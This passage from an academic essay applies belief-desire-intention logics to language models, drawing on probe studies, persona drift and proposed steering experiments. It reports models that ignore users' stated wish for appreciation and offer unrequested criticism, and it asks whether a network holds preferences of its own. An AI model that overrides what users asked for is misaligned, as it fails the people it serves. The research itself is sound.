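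That result may not extend to long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, also trained their probe on prompts that call for wrong answers. They measured

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

over a set of yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. For questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the margin became negative. For basic science questions it stayed positive. In another script, two models argued for and against being conscious, and the readings began to oscillate after a few turns. That is what one would expect if the probe followed whichever character was speaking. Read this way, the probe could give opposite results on alternate lines of the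 scene at the door although neither character had changed its mind.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results do not conflict with these. Running their probe on the two-sided argument would show whether the activations keep a steady record of the default view throughout. Even then, whose view the probe finds would depend partly on the labels used to train it. Andreas trained a probe to find the author, whereas these researchers trained theirs to find the truth, and the same activations could encode both.

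### Representing an intention without having it

Write R_N q for "the network represents that q". Then

R_N(I_c p)

means that the network represents c as intending p, while

I_c p

means that c does intend p. The difference is easy to see when c is a real user, whose intentions the network can get wrong. It also matters for the assistant, which may represent what a user wants without intending to provide it.

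Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found this combination in a study of people sharing things they had made. Each message ended in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or blunt criticism. In all six models tested, a probe at the end of the message identified which the sender wanted with 100 per cent accuracy, even for wordings it had not seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted appreciation, three of the models offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43 per cent of replies. For these replies, with u as the user and a as the assistant,

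R_N(I_u(u receives appreciation without criticism))

is well supported, while

I_a(u receives appreciation without criticism)

is not. A probe that finds "appreciation" in the activations has found the content of the user's intention, and nothing about the probe's accuracy makes that intention the assistant's.

Kwon then steered the three models towards "appreciation", after which they withheld unrequested feedback in 85 to 98 per cent of replies. The steering also suppressed criticism that users had asked for. In one model, the share of replies to these users that contained feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent. An assistant that believed everybody wanted praise would behave the same way. As with the cheese in the maze, the steering may therefore have changed a belief, here one about the user, rather than a goal. If so, it did not turn a represented intention into one of the assistant's own.

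An invented character has no life outside the text, so here the two formulas are closer together. They are still different. If the guard wrongly suspects the courier of planning a theft, the network has to represent

B_guard I_courier(the parcel is stolen)

without representing the courier as intending a theft. For the courier to have an intention, the network must at least represent it as the courier's own and use it in writing what the courier does.

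### Agents that a prompt can create

BDI logics usually begin with a fixed list of agents, numbered 1 to n. This works for a warehouse with six robots, but a prompt can introduce a new agent, such as a locksmith, that nobody could have listed when training ended. Names don't reliably identify agents either, because "the guard" refers to different characters in different conversations, and one character may be both "the guard" and "the courier's sister".

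In the 1990s, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern developed logics that separate agents from their names. An agent may have several names or none, and several agents may share one. The logics therefore distinguish "everyone called n knows p" from "someone called n knows p". If a scene has two agents called "guard" and only one knows where the key is, the second sentence is true and the first is false. Names can also be relative, like "my neighbour".

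Term-modal logic, which Melvin Fitting, Lars Thalmann and Andrei Voronkov introduced in 2001, allows any term of ordinary first-order logic as the subscript, including a variable. The sentence

∃x (Guard(x) ∧ I_x(the door is shut))

means that some guard intends the door to be shut. It needs no list of guards, and it stays meaningful when the next prompt adds another.

These ideas suggest a truth condition for a language model. Let x be the text so far, t a term such as "the guard" or "the speaker", and c the character that t refers to in x. Then:

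- B_t p is true at x if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what the network encodes as c's beliefs when it is about to write c's next words.
- I_t p is true at x if and only if, in that same state, the network encodes p as c's aim, and changing the encoded aim would change c's conduct to match.

When t is "the speaker", c is the persona active at that point. B_speaker p can then be true on one line and false on the next because the speaker has changed, which would explain why the probe's output oscillates even though no persona has changed its belief. If c is silent, a researcher can start c's turn and read the network's state there. The courier's intention while the guard is talking is therefore a fact about what the network would do if the courier's turn came next.

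This requires more of the encoding map, which has to assign each attitude to a character as well as a content to each state. Feng and colleagues' probe, which detects which name goes with which country, is a model for this. A similar probe would have to detect which character goes with "wants the door shut".

### The same intention in a new conversation

Suppose the courier decides to use the left of two equally good doors, and the user closes the conversation. The next day, the same user starts a new conversation with the same opening prompt. Does the courier in the new conversation still intend to use the left door?

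On Chalmers's account, a new thread brings a new quasi-agent unless memory connects it to an earlier thread. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is one lasting object even though many computers store and update it. A conversation can likewise pass between machines, and the persona may count as a single interlocutor if it stays consistent enough throughout.

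The persona can change even within a thread. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. If the persona changes partway through a thread, the bearer of the intention may not persist to the end of it.

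Two couriers with the same character need not share an intention either, just as twins can both intend to become doctors without sharing one plan. For the intention to be the same, the earlier choice has to influence the later one. Researchers can easily check this when the doors are equally good. If the new courier chooses left half the time, nothing has carried over. If it chooses left every time even with no history, it just prefers left doors. But if it always chooses left when given yesterday's conversation, and always right when given a version edited so that the earlier courier chose right, the choice has carried over through the text.

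Copying makes it harder to say whose intention it is. A user can split a conversation in two after the courier has chosen. Both couriers then have an equal claim to the original intention, but one may keep it while the other gives it up, so they can't be the same agent after the split. A logic with terms can handle this by giving the two branches different names that refer to the same courier before the split and to different couriers after it.

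### Evidence that would favour one bearer

Researchers could edit one character's aim and see how far the effect spreads. For example, they could find the state that encodes a courier's aim and change it from "open" to "shut".

If the persona is the bearer, the courier should stop looking for the key, and the guard should keep hiding it until the courier's behaviour gives the guard a reason to stop. If the guard's aim changes at once, or characters in the next story also start shutting doors, the state belongs to something wider than the courier. An effect that ends with the conversation would be evidence that the bearer is Chalmers's thread, whereas a goal that appears in unrelated conversations, whoever is speaking, would be evidence that it is the network.

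The assistant alone would be the better candidate if its own aims stayed active whatever role the model played. For instance, the user might mention halfway through the scene that a real person is locked in. If the model drops the story to help, researchers could check whether a state encoding the assistant's concern for the user was already present during the courier's lines, and whether erasing it makes the model continue the story.

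A result from Marks and colleagues suggests that a preference can come from something other than the character who is speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a probability problem, which it likes, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before the training that produced the Assistant, the network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability in such tests. The Assistant was not choosing these words, because they were part of the user's message. Either the network has acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences influence the other characters the network writes. Steering along the Assistant axis might separate these explanations. The Assistant's influence is the more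 likely explanation if the bias towards heads disappears as the activations move away from the Assistant, whereas the network is the better candidate for having the preference if the bias stays the same whichever persona is active.
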